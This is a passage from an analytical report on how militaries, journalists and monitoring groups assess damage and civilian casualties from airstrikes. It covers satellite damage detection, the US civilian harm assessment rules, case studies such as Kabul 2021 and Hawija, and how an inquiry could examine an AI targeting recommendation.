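Automated damage assessment could ease the shortage of analysts. In the most common method, a model receives two aligned images of the same place, taken before and after an event. It outlines the buildings in the earlier image, looks for changes inside each outline and grades the damage to each building.

Radar can detect damage at night and through cloud or smoke. A radar satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes. An intact building returns nearly the same echo on every pass, while a collapsed one scatters the signal differently. In *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* (2025), Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek used data from the European Sentinel-1 satellites to track the similarity of successive echoes, known as coherence, through the first year of the war. They treated a lasting drop in coherence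 as damage. Their method detected 92.5% of the damage that United Nations analysts had marked, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. It classed 191,263 buildings as damaged or destroyed, about three-fifths of those in Gaza.

Ollie Ballinger's *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) relies on a standard statistical test instead. For each pixel, it compares the average strength of the echo before and after the fighting began:

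t = (mean after − mean before) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the usual variation between images, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images before and after. A large positive or negative value means the change is bigger than ordinary variation would explain. Ballinger measured success by how often a randomly chosen damaged building scored higher than a randomly chosen undamaged one. This happened 88% of the time in Ukraine and 81% in Gaza. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are not directly comparable with Scher and Van Den Hoek's, because the measures differ.

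Assessing damage in finer detail requires higher-resolution images. The dataset BRIGHT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, pairs ordinary images from before natural and man-made disasters with radar images from after them, at a resolution of one metre or better. The older standard, xBD, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2019, has about 850,000 building outlines from 19 natural disasters, with each building given one of four grades from "no damage" to "destroyed". The winning model in the competition built around xBD scored about 0.80 out of 1 on a combined measure of finding buildings and grading their damage. Models tend to do worst on the middle grades.

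Military users should be cautious with all these numbers. Floods and hurricanes damage buildings differently from a penetrating bomb, which can leave a small hole in the roof and wreck every floor beneath it. Researchers also scored the models against answers that came largely from people looking at satellite pictures. A score of 92.5% therefore measures how well the software agreed with those people, who couldn't see inside the buildings either. Better cameras will not solve this problem. Even a model that always agreed with them would wrongly classify the tyre warehouse as "destroyed", though it would do so within minutes instead of days.

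The software may be more useful for finding damage around a target than for assessing the target itself. The army already knows which building it bombed, but it may not have noticed that a house two streets away lost a wall. Suppose a series of strikes on a town of 10,000 buildings damages 20 that nobody aimed at. If Scher and Van Den Hoek's rates applied, the software would flag 18 or 19 of the 20, along with about 120 undamaged buildings, so only about one flag in seven would be right. If all 20 were among the 300 buildings nearest to the strikes and staff searched only those, there would be three or four false alarms, and more than four flags in five would be right. The resulting list of about 22 buildings would be short enough for someone to telephone the town and ask who lived in them. The rates might well be worse for single strikes than for a year of heavy bombing, however, and Sentinel-1's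 images are too coarse to show a missing wall, so an army would need sharper ones.

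## How reports of civilian casualties are checked

When someone reports that a US strike hurt civilians, the military conducts a civilian harm assessment, separate from its combat assessment, to decide whether the strike probably did. Many of the reports come from outside the military, so this review may be its best chance of learning that it misidentified a target, such as the tyre warehouse.

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction also known as DoDI 3000.17. They seem to have remained in force into 2026. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Army proposed scrapping the instruction in February 2025, and the Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026. In June, the Department of War (2026) still listed it among the references for a new memorandum. Federal law requires the Pentagon to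 have a civilian casualty policy and to follow it. The inspector general doubts that the Pentagon can meet these requirements, because the programme has lost many of its staff and the Army stopped paying for the database meant to hold the assessments.

### From a message to a verdict

Suppose two employees died in the warehouse. A cousin posts photographs with the name of the district, and a charity forwards the post to the military through a web form. The report goes to a civilian harm assessment cell, a team that works for the combatant command and also takes reports from aircrews, other agencies, journalists and social media. None of the six reports that US Africa Command acted on in 2025 came from its own forces. Civil society groups submitted two through its web form, and the other four came from open sources, according to the Department of Defense's annual report.

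The cell needs a date, a time and a specific location, plus some indication that people were hurt and that US forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, staff should try to get it from the sender. In the initial review that follows, they look for other reports of the same event and search the records of operations for a matching strike. If they find no matching strike, they can recommend closing the case.

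How widely staff search strongly affects which strikes they find. In a hypothetical city of 200 square kilometres with 60 strikes a day, spread evenly, a search within one kilometre of the reported spot returns about one strike from that day. If the report or the log is wrong by eight kilometres, staff have to search an area the size of the city, which returns all 60. A wide search finds badly recorded strikes that a narrow one misses, but it produces more candidates than staff have time to examine. The instruction calls for "appropriately sized" windows of place and time but doesn't give a size.

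If a strike matches the casualty report, the case can go on to a full assessment. Reviewers look at strike video, other imagery, intelligence reports and operational records. Where practicable, they should also search social media and interview witnesses. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part in the initial check or the full assessment. The reviewers' report should give the number of dead and injured (or a range), explain how the harm happened and draw lessons from it. It can also recommend a formal investigation.

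The standard, which the instruction defines generously, is whether US operations "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. The report meets it if there is reason to believe a US strike hurt civilians and the other available information doesn't provide *greater* reason to believe it didn't. Read literally, this means evenly balanced evidence is enough. Reviewers don't need imagery either. If the army has no video of the warehouse, the cousin's photographs and a matching strike could be enough, and the lack of video shouldn't count against the family.

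The combatant commander, or someone they appoint, then approves the result, sends it back for more work or gives the case to another unit. The reviewers may have had no part in the strike, but the command responsible for it still makes the decision.

If the command accepts that a strike caused civilian casualties, it normally publishes the date, place and number of casualties in a report due at least once a quarter. It may acknowledge the harm to the family, express condolences or make a payment, but it doesn't have to. It decided against payments for all three of the 2025 strikes in Yemen in which it accepted that civilians had died. The lessons should go to the command's own staff and to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Accepting that a strike caused casualties doesn't mean that anyone broke the law, and reviewers who find credible information about a possible violation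 report it separately.

If the answer is no, the command publishes a brief explanation and keeps the file. It must reopen the case or start an investigation if new information could change the result.

The two verdicts are labelled "credible" and "non-credible" in older files, and most writing about them still uses these terms. Under the instruction, staff are to avoid both words in public. "Non-credible" was particularly misleading because it often meant only that the military could not confirm a report.

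### Checking the verdicts on the ground

The best evidence of how reliable the process is comes from the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, before the current rules. For *The Uncounted* (2017), published in The New York Times Magazine, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. To calculate a rate of civilian casualties, they chose three areas of different sizes: the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara and the Aden district of eastern Mosul. There they visited the sites of all 103 airstrikes from the period of Islamic State control, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They examined wreckage, interviewed survivors and officials, studied satellite pictures and asked the US-led coalition about its strikes at those coordinates.

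In a sample of 103 coalition strikes, about one in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths from 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. At that rate, 103 strikes would on average include fewer than one that killed a civilian.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the official rate includes strikes on open country, while the survey covered places where people lived. But this can explain only part of the gap. Even if only a fifth of all the strikes in Iraq hit built-up areas, and every acknowledged death happened there, the official rate for those areas would be about one in 31, still six times lower than the survey's. In about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, Khan and Gopal also found no discernible Islamic State target nearby. That suggests many misidentifications, although a target could have left before the journalists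 arrived.

For her second project, Khan requested 1,390 of the military's own assessments of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and sued when the military failed to provide them. She eventually received more than 1,300, most of which The New York Times published in December 2021. The military had accepted about 215 reports of civilian casualties, roughly one in six, and rejected about 1,100. Khan and her colleagues then reported from the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 cases, they located the exact point of impact and found survivors or witnesses, and they checked the casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

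*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) compares the files with this reporting. The number of casualties verified on the ground was nearly double the number the military had acknowledged. The military's documents mentioned dead or injured children in 27% of the accepted cases, compared with 62% in the ground sample. Misidentification was a factor in 4% of the accepted cases, but a major factor at 17% of the casualty sites the newspaper visited.

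The last pair of figures matters most for learning about targets. Four per cent of 215 is about nine cases, from more than three years of bombing. The 17% comes from a small sample. If it represents 6 of the 35 sites, the true share could, allowing only for chance, be anywhere from about 8% to 33%, which is still well above 4%. The effect of how the sites were chosen is harder to judge. Reporters can't pick sites at random in a war zone, and they may have reached more of the large, well-documented attacks.

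The military seldom learned much even from the cases it accepted. Just under 12% led to a full investigation, and only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. In all the files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which officials had visited the site and another in which they had interviewed survivors or witnesses. A former senior US military official told Khan that "inside the military, you would almost never know" that you had misidentified a target.

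### Why sound reports failed

Most reports were rejected before anyone watched a video. More than half of the rejections were made because no strike had been recorded in the area, and about a quarter because the report lacked details such as a specific location or a date within a 48-hour range.

**Incomplete logs** therefore seriously undermined the checking of casualty reports. One officer wrote in a file that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". For a strike in April 2016 that killed eight civilians, the military gave Airwars coordinates in west Mosul, where residents told Khan that there had been no such strike. The file listed an apartment complex more than eight kilometres away, on the other side of the city. In another case, the military rejected a report of dozens of deaths in Mosul's al-Shifa district in February 2017 because it had no record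 of a strike there. It accepted ten deaths after a second report of the same attack. The New York Times documented 20 deaths in and around the first building alone.

Staff also rejected reports that could match too many strikes. They rejected a report of very heavy casualties near a hospital in the Mosul Jadida district on 17 March 2017 because it did not give the time of day, which they needed to narrow down the many strikes in the area.

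Poor video was the main weakness in the cases that went further in the review. Aircraft film a strike to show whether the weapon worked, and the footage often ends within seconds or minutes, before survivors can climb out of a collapsed building. After strikes on Tabqa in Syria in March 2017, Airwars reported civilian deaths at a former fire station and a bakery. The military had no footage of the first strike and two minutes of the second, partly obscured by heat and smoke. It said publicly that it had reviewed "available information and the strike video" and found insufficient evidence. In a case from Mosul, an officer had only a few seconds of video and was about to reject the report. After repeated requests, the officer obtained more footage, which showed civilians caught in the blast.

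**Unfamiliarity with the area** led a reviewing officer to dismiss a report that a strike in January 2017 had hit a funeral in al-Shifa. The officer searched for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But Muslim funerals are rarely held at cemeteries, and the thumbnail of the video attached to the report showed the entrance to a house.

Units that reviewed their own strikes could submit very short assessments. After a strike near Raqqa in December 2016, a special operations unit reviewed its own strikes and found no evidence of civilian casualties. Its one-paragraph assessment gave no details of the footage.

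The clearest example of new evidence being ignored is the case of a January 2017 strike that killed three civilians at a house in Mosul's Dhubat district. That May, US Air Force analysts in Qatar told Khan that a coalition strike had probably landed about 30 metres from her coordinates. Airwars reported the deaths to the coalition in July, and the coalition rejected the report for lack of detail. The New York Times then supplied the exact location and dozens of pages of evidence. The coalition reopened the case in late 2018 but rejected it again in 2020, saying it had taken no action in the area, although the US analysts had identified a probable strike there almost three years earlier.

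The 2023 instruction addresses several of these failures on paper, though rules about reviews cannot correct a wrong coordinate in a strike log. It requires reviewers to be uninvolved and the cells to include people who understand the local language and culture, and it can require a case to be reopened when relevant new information appears.

For the three Yemen strikes, the unit involved neither visited the sites nor interviewed witnesses, because the areas were contested. Central Command still accepted reports of 153 deaths on the basis of intelligence, imagery and open sources. But these were among the most publicised attacks of the campaign. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still open in February 2026, about nine months after the bombing ended. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the Pentagon's cuts have left it without the capacity to investigate such cases.

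### How outside recorders work

Outside groups supply much of the information on civilian casualties that the military reviews. Airwars submitted the reports behind most of the assessments in Khan's files. Its researchers search news sites, social media and official statements in local languages, and collect everything about an event in one file, including any names of the dead they can find. When sources disagree on the number of deaths, the researchers record a minimum and a maximum.

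They also use geolocation to try to establish where the event happened. The cousin's photograph might show a water tower behind the warehouse and a bend in the road. If a researcher finds the same tower and bend in a satellite image, they can replace "the east of town" with coordinates, and the military can search a much smaller area.

Airwars then grades the evidence. An event is "confirmed" if a military has accepted responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources report it and there is evidence that the accused military was active nearby, and "weak" if it rests on a single source. It is "contested" if sources blame different parties, and "discounted" if later evidence indicates that the dead were fighters or that someone else was responsible. The grades concern who died and who killed them, so an event can be "confirmed" even if nobody knows whether the building was the right target.

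Such counts can be too low or too high. They miss deaths that nobody posts about, which are probably common where an armed group punishes people for using phones. They can include one event twice if two villages claim it. A family may describe a dead fighter as a shopkeeper, and a government under attack has reason to exaggerate civilian deaths. When several air forces bomb the same city, it is hard to tell which one caused a death, and the military's own logs, if accurate, are better evidence of this than anything an outsider has.

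Airwars triggered more than half of roughly 1,300 assessments, and the military accepted about 215 cases from all sources. Even if all the accepted cases had come from Airwars, the military would have accepted fewer than a third of Airwars' reports. The true share is lower because some of the accepted cases came from the military's own units, but the totals don't show how much lower.

The counts for Yemen are closer together. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) lists 46 incidents between December 2023 and May 2025, with 213 dead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 208 of them died during President Trump's second term, compared with the Pentagon's count of 153. The 15 open incidents could account for some or all of the difference. The two counts may differ most in the number of incidents, since the Pentagon's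 total comes from only three.

### The argument from secret intelligence

Officials often reply that they have information outsiders lack. The US Director of National Intelligence made this argument in July 2016, when the Obama administration estimated that 473 strikes outside its main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Outside groups had counted from about 200 to more than 900. The argument has some merit. A researcher can't tell from a photograph of a dead man in ordinary clothes whether he commanded a rocket unit, while an intelligence agency may have listened to his calls for months. Aircrews also sometimes see civilian casualties that nobody else has reported.

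The two kinds of evidence can be compared in several cases. In April 2015, three coalition strikes hit an electricity substation in Mosul's Aden district. The military rejected a report of dozens of deaths because a witness's account of the third bomb didn't match its imagery, although the witness was right that there were three strikes. After Khan visited the site and reported at least 18 deaths, the military accepted that number.

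In early 2017, planners were about to strike a house in Iraq that they believed only Islamic State fighters slept in. Then someone noticed three children on the roof. By the next day, staff had added the children to the casualty estimate and relabelled the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the higher estimate without approval from superiors. The strike went ahead and killed 12 civilians, according to The New York Times, which found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the point of impact. Islamic State did have sleeping quarters across the street, but the strike left them untouched.

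Intelligence was also wrong about who had died. In spring 2016, US officials told Australia that a strike in Mosul had killed Neil Prakash, an Islamic State recruiter. Months later he turned up alive, trying to cross into Turkey. The military accepted that the strike had killed four civilians. Hathaway and Khan count at least four strikes in which the high-value target used to justify the risk to civilians was absent or survived.

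The two kinds of evidence can also work well together. US Africa Command had acknowledged that an airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, its staff re-examined the command's own footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

These cases don't show how often the military is right. Journalists look for official mistakes, and the military rarely publishes the evidence that might vindicate it, so the known comparisons make it look worse than it is. Some of the 1,100 rejected reports must have been wrong or about another country's aircraft. But the cases do show why secret intelligence can't establish by itself whether a report is true. The intelligence used to dismiss a report often comes from the same file used to choose the target, so it can repeat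 the original mistake, as it did in the warehouse's damage report.

### Which errors the process can detect

The process is best suited to detecting harm to bystanders. The standard is whether civilians were hurt, which reviewers can determine without deciding whether the target was correct.

An assessment of a casualty report can detect misidentification if the reviewer looks beyond the casualties. In November 2016, a US task force north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for explosive material. It bombed a truck that had left the compound, interpreted the flash as a secondary explosion and then got approval to strike three buildings. The later assessment found no secondary explosion and concluded that the supposed explosives factory was "more likely a cotton gin". The reviewers had found a mistake an army could learn from, but they recommended no full investigation,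 on the grounds that it would produce no new information or lessons.

Such discoveries also depend on who the victims know. In September 2015, a strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians after analysts took men opening and closing a gate for "access control". The assessment of the strike is dated February 2017 and was done partly because a relative, a Yale professor, had written about the victims in The New York Times.

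A misidentification that hurts nobody can go unreviewed. Commands must assess reports of casualties, but each commander decides when damage to a civilian building deserves an assessment. If the warehouse had been empty that night, its owner might have had no case to bring. The military also doesn't count a dead man as a civilian casualty if it still believes he was a fighter, so the original mistake can go undetected.

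A reviewer will find a stale or wrong record only if they open the target folder and check how old its contents are. The instruction requires an explanation of how the harm came about, but its minimum list of data to keep includes a description of the target and the weapon and leaves out the age of the intelligence and any software involved. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments and found that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. The older files had no boxes for causes, which made it hard to count how often any one cause recurred. The Army stopped funding the database that would have standardised the records.

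Checking casualty reports cannot identify targets that the army missed, such as a barn full of rockets it never bombed, because nobody files a casualty report when there was no strike.

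## How militaries investigate their own strikes

A casualty assessment ends when a command decides whether a strike probably hurt civilians. A formal investigation also covers how the harm happened and who, if anyone, was at fault. In the warehouse case, the assessment might establish that two employees died. An investigator could make the database staff explain why nobody had checked the entry for four years, take the analyst's account under oath, and recommend a change.

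US commands may conduct an investigation in addition to an assessment or instead of one. The Department of Defense says an investigation may be appropriate when an assessment leaves questions open, when someone may have committed misconduct, or when the matter is complex or significant enough for a closer inquiry. The command largely decides whether to investigate. US Africa Command opened investigations into two of the six reports it acted on in 2025.

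### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them to trial. Additional Protocol I makes commanders responsible for starting an inquiry and reporting violations. Jennifer Maddocks, who teaches law at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Series* that the law of armed conflict sets no standards for these investigations, except that they must be capable of establishing whether someone broke the law and, if so, who did it and why. An army may investigate through its own chain of command.

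Human rights law is stricter where it applies. In *Al-Skeini*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom because a commander had played a key part in the investigation. In *Hanan*, the court accepted an imperfect German investigation because the deaths occurred during active hostilities.

In 2019, the Geneva Academy and the International Committee of the Red Cross published the non-binding *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* to try to set a common standard. They advise that investigations be independent of anyone with a stake in the result, and thorough, meaning that investigators take every feasible step to collect evidence, including from the site and from witnesses. Speed matters because witnesses leave and rubble is cleared. The appearance of independence also matters. *Whose perception of justice?*, an article in the Red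 Cross's law journal, treats it as a separate problem from independence itself, with consequences for both victims and suspects.

All of this is of limited help for learning, because the legal duty to investigate starts with a suspected violation, and a strike can hit the wrong target without breaking the law. The guidelines recommend administrative investigations for such cases, though an army may be legally free to skip them. Maddocks thinks these investigations can be very effective at establishing what happened.

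### Regulation 15-6

The US Army conducts most of its administrative investigations under Army Regulation 15-6, and the Navy and Air Force have equivalents. A commander signs an order that appoints an investigating officer and states what the officer must find out. The officer is normally senior to the people whose conduct is in question. The officer collects documents and interviews witnesses, and may put them under oath. Anyone suspected of an offence can refuse to answer. The officer then writes findings and recommendations. The evidence must show that each finding is more likely than not to be true. A military lawyer reviews the file, and the commander who ordered the investigation accepts, changes or rejects the result.

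The questions in the commander's order can determine what the investigating officer learns. If the commander asks only whether the aircrew followed the rules of engagement, the officer could answer yes without ever opening the target database.

A well-staffed investigation can trace a misidentification to a single step. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and visited the site. They found that the coordinates the crew had entered led to an open field, and that the crew then chose the hospital, a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description of their real target. The military published a redacted version of the file, over 3,000 pages long, and disciplined 16 people, though it concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

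Other investigations barely begin. In March 2019, a US strike hit a crowd at Baghuz, Syria. According to Hathaway and Khan, an analyst wrote in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children", and the ground unit that had ordered the strike then assessed the casualties itself. *Towards Accountability* (Ramming Chappell, 2024) cites Baghuz as a strike that was flagged as a possible war crime but not investigated.

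### Ten deaths in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. According to published accounts, people, not software, chose the car, but the case shows what each stage of a US inquiry can uncover.

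At a Pentagon briefing the next day, Major General Hank Taylor said the strike had "successfully hit the target" and that "significant secondary explosions" pointed to explosives in the car (CNN, 2021). Central Command had already acknowledged that civilians might have died. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous".

Reporters reached the house, but US investigators could not. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in a briefing that he knew of no option for putting investigators on the ground. The New York Times and The Washington Post published their findings on 10 September. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had spent the day driving colleagues around. The Times had security camera footage of him filling containers with water at the office, and found no sign of a second large explosion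 at the house.

A week later, General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted the mistake. CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021) gives his account almost hour by hour. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about coming attacks, in which a white Corolla came up repeatedly. Up to six drones watched a compound that the team associated with Islamic State's Afghan branch. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m., and the team followed it for eight hours and saw men load what it took for explosives. The flash after the missile hit most likely came from a propane tank behind the car.

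A match is easy to find among sixty reports. If each report had a one-in-twenty chance of accidentally matching an innocent car's movements that day, independently of the others, an innocent car would match three on average, and only about one such car in 22 would match none. Some of the reports also contradicted each other, which gave the team more ways to find support for what it already believed.

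The Pentagon then asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, to review the strike independently. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved, and announced its results on 3 November. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him attributing the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the strike team also failed to notice a child just before the strike. Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand.

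*No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that the responsible commanders proposed improvements and recommended no discipline. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the improvements, and no one lost a job or rank. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the published facts did not justify ruling out recklessness or criminal negligence, and that the Pentagon had released a fact sheet but not the full report, which is classified.

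Secrecy also limited what outsiders could learn from the strike. In January 2023, The New York Times published parts of Central Command's first investigation, obtained through a lawsuit. Within minutes of the strike, analysts had reported possible civilian deaths, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead, but the military did not publicly admit the civilian deaths until 19 days after the strike.

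According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said's team reviewed the same data and intelligence that the strike team had used. This was a sensible way to find out how the strike team misread them, but it could reveal little about how often other teams make the same mistake. Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about the wider drone programme from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the findings as too narrow for this reason, and confirmation bias can also affect strikes outside evacuations.

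### What US investigators left out

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, is the largest outside review of US investigations. It analysed 228 military investigation reports on alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and drew on interviews with officers, officials and civil society experts.

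Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases, or about 49, and visited the site in 16%, or about 36. Some made up for this by meeting witnesses elsewhere or asking local people for photographs. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, written by members of the research team, reports that investigators rarely explained why they had left these steps out, yet commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions.

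These figures are low, but still much higher than in Khan's files of casualty assessments from the later air war, which include a single site visit. The two sets differ in more than procedure, since the US had many more troops on the ground in Afghanistan. The 228 cases also exclude incidents the military never investigated, so they cannot show how often it investigated strikes.

An investigation in Mosul's al-Jadida district best shows the value of a visit. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers there brought down a building and killed more than 100 civilians. Twelve investigators spent several weeks on the case and learned that dozens of people had been sheltering in the basement, which neither the US nor its Iraqi partners had known. The snipers had apparently been identified correctly, so an inquiry that looked only at the target would have found nothing wrong.

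The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) relays another finding from the study. An unpublished Pentagon analysis of strikes in Afghanistan found that in 90% of the cases it examined, the first damage assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. Because these were all cases where casualties had come to light, the figure measures how often aerial assessments missed known casualties, not how often all aerial assessments were wrong.

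The researchers also found no systematic way of passing lessons from investigations between commands, so a unit in Iraq could repeat a mistake that investigators had explained in Afghanistan.

### Israel's debriefs and fact-finding mechanism

The Israeli military formally separates learning from criminal justice. To learn from an operation, a unit holds an operational debrief in which soldiers explain what they did. Israeli law restricts using their statements as evidence against them, which encourages candour. But a debrief conducted by the unit's own commanders is a poor basis for deciding whether anyone in the unit committed a crime.

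The army therefore set up the General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism in 2014 to examine exceptional incidents, after a public commission recommended changes. A senior officer leads it, and its members come from outside the chain of command of the unit involved. They collect documents, footage and testimony and report to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer. The Advocate General can close the case, recommend disciplinary or operational steps, or order a criminal investigation by the military police. Complainants can appeal to the attorney general.

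The dispute over whether Israel adequately investigates its own strikes predates its use of AI. Schmitt (2011) discussed it in *Investigating Violations of International Law in Armed Conflict*, after the 22-day Gaza operation of 2008–09. Israel says its Military Advocate General decides independently, under civilian supervision. Critics point out that the same office advises the army on the law before strikes, so it may have to judge attacks under rules it helped write.

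The Israeli rights group Yesh Din counted 664 incidents that the mechanism had handled from three rounds of fighting in Gaza between 2014 and 2021. More than four-fifths closed without a criminal investigation, and one led to an indictment. Many strikes that kill civilians are lawful, so a low rate of prosecution doesn't prove that the investigations were bad. But the army publishes few of its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the low rate reflects lawful strikes or bad investigations.

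By August 2024, the Israeli military had reported 74 criminal investigations from the war that began in October 2023. Of these, 52 concerned the death or mistreatment of detainees, 13 the theft of enemy weapons, three the destruction of property and six the unlawful use of force. At most the nine cases in the last two categories could have concerned attacks, and those may have involved shootings or demolitions by soldiers instead.

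Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, approached the question from outside. It collected 52 cases from English-language media in which Israel had said, between October 2023 and June 2025, that it would investigate or had investigated harm by its forces in Gaza or the West Bank. The results were:

| Outcome by the end of June 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 1 |
| Violation or error found, no prison sentence | 5 |
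| Closed without finding fault | 7 |
| Still under review or no reported result | 39 |

The prison sentence was for abusing detainees. The group's critics could fairly object that some results may have gone unreported and that complex cases take years. Israel answered that it examines every credible allegation and had dozens of military police investigations under way. For learning from mistakes, the 39 cases matter more than the one conviction, because an army that takes two years to establish a cause may have repeated the error many times by then.

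A military can investigate its own strikes quickly. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen and killed seven people. Four days later, the army announced that officers had wrongly believed the cars carried Hamas gunmen, and that the attacks had broken its procedures. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. Australia, which had lost a citizen in the attacks, sent Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to review the inquiry. He broadly agreed with its account of the errors. The army showed him the drone footage without the audio, which might have revealed how the operators convinced themselves that the cars carried gunmen.

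### Hawija

The Dutch inquiry into the bombing of Hawija was more independent but much slower. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s attacked an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town. The explosives inside went off, destroying much of the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly admit its role until journalists revealed it in 2019.

A commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025. It concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence and lacked its own information about who lived near the factory. It also found that the defence ministry had failed to investigate the civilian deaths properly and had given parliament wrong or incomplete information. A commission inside the chain of command might have reached the conclusion about intelligence, but it would have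 had more trouble reaching the others because they concerned the ministry itself.

The commission was independent but still lacked some of the evidence it needed. Nearly ten years after the attack, and soon after the commission reported, the ministry announced that it had found, at an air base, a video of the attack that officials had long said no longer existed. The factory was a correct target, so Hawija is mainly a case of harm to bystanders, but an investigator of a mistaken identification would depend on the same kind of recording.

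### Investigating a software recommendation

The Center for Civilians in Conflict (2023) notes that inquiries into remote strikes may examine the decision process and the quality and sources of the intelligence, as well as footage. That scope includes a model's output, but investigators would need to do more than add a question about AI to examine it properly.

Suppose an officer opens an inquiry three weeks after the warehouse strike. By then, the supplier has updated the detection model twice, and the database staff have deleted the old entry. The order to preserve evidence therefore has to go out within hours of a suspected error and cover the model, its settings, the inputs and the display as the analyst saw it.

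Replaying the recommendation on the saved model shows only what happened in that one case. To learn whether the fault is widespread, an engineer can run the same model on images of 500 haulage yards known to be civilian. If it labels trucks as military in 60 of them, the army should withdraw every pending target that depends on that label, much as regulators ground a type of aircraft. If it does so in only one, the investigating officer should spend the time on the database instead.

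The officer should also test the human decision, for example by showing 20 analysts from another unit the same screen, mixed in with unrelated cases, without telling them what happened. If 18 approve the warehouse as a target, replacing the original analyst would achieve little. If only two do, the original analyst's training or workload needs attention. Asking the analysts whether they would have spotted the mistake is a weaker test, because the question tells them there was one.

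An infantry colonel can't do most of this alone. The inquiry needs engineers who did not build the system. It also needs help from the supplier, which may have the old model and its training records and may employ the only people who understand them. The army has to secure access to all of these in the contract, before any incident. The supplier should not run the tests, because it has an interest in finding that the analyst was careless.

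No published investigation of a strike has replayed an AI targeting recommendation in this way. The closest precedents involve older automated systems. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, US Navy investigators recovered data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported it descending towards the ship. The sensors had been right, so the investigators could look for the fault in the displays and in how the crew had read the data. In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. A British board found that the system had classified the jet as a missile using criteria that were too broad.

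Engineers could read the rules that both systems followed, but they can't read a learned model in the same way, so a wider test, like the one on other haulage yards, matters more for a learned model than it did in 1988. The Vincennes investigators also knew which system to examine, whereas the reviewers of the al-Qaim strike could not establish whether AI had played any part. An inquiry into a strike with a suspected database error, such as the strike on the school in Minab, would need the records as they stood at the time as much as the model then in use.

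### Learning and punishment

The analyst who approved the warehouse as a target probably knows best why it looked convincing, but also has the most to lose by explaining it. If the analyst stopped reading the entries after the first hundred, saying so would be very useful to an investigator but would also be a confession.

In civil aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention makes preventing accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes assigning blame. Prosecutors can still act, but are supposed to run a separate inquiry. The rules also limit the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements. The country that built the aircraft may take part and bring advisers from the manufacturer, but the investigating authority stays in charge. The manufacturer's role would be a reasonable model for Palantir's in an inquiry into Maven.

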